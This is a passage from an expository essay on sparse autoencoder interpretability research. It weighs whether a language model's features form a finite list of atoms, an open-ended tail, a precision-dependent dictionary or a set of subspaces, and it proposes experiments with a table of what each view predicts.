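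Alternatively, a dictionary may exist only at a chosen precision. Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture already includes a permitted error, and the definition of a dictionary could too. The L1 penalty can't set this precision, because it keeps favoring additional latents. A penalty on each latent in the dictionary would make the dictionary finite, but the result would depend on the size of that penalty.

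The dictionary could also be finite if its entries are subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of individual latents matched poorly between SAEs of different designs, but the coordinates these SAEs gave to points on a particular curve matched closely. However, they note that any SAE that reconstructs the data accurately must preserve its shape. Some of the match in coordinates was therefore guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the curves are the model's basic units.

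To separate these views, researchers could train SAEs of increasing size from several seeds on the same language model. They would need an L0 high enough for the true features and no L1 penalty, since otherwise latents could split under every view. They would also need a stricter match than 0.7, such as 0.95, and more data for the larger SAEs. The views then make different predictions:

| View | Existing latents as SAEs grow | New latents | What recurs across seeds |
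|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of atoms | Stay the same | Eventually unused or duplicates | A number of latents that levels off |
| Stable core, open-ended tail | Common ones stay the same | Increasingly rare | A number of latents that keeps growing |
| Dictionary at a chosen precision | Give way to narrower ones | Close to existing ones | Few individual latents along a continuous feature |
| Finite list of subspaces | Shift within their subspace | Mostly within known subspaces | A number of subspaces that levels off |

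An SAE smaller than a very long finite list could not distinguish that list from an open-ended tail. The precision view is easier to test, and results on embeddings count against it as a general account. In Peng and colleagues' data, larger SAEs had about as many common latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. When Peng and colleagues instead divided the embeddings into clusters, all the clusters became smaller as their number increased. An SAE's L0 and number of latents partly determine how common its latents are, so the comparison is only suggestive.

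The precision view could still be right for particular features. For dates, researchers could check whether the 12 latents for months split in SAEs several times larger. If the larger SAEs still have 12, the model probably represents months as units. If they have about 50, each covering roughly a week, the number 12 came from the size of the smaller SAE.
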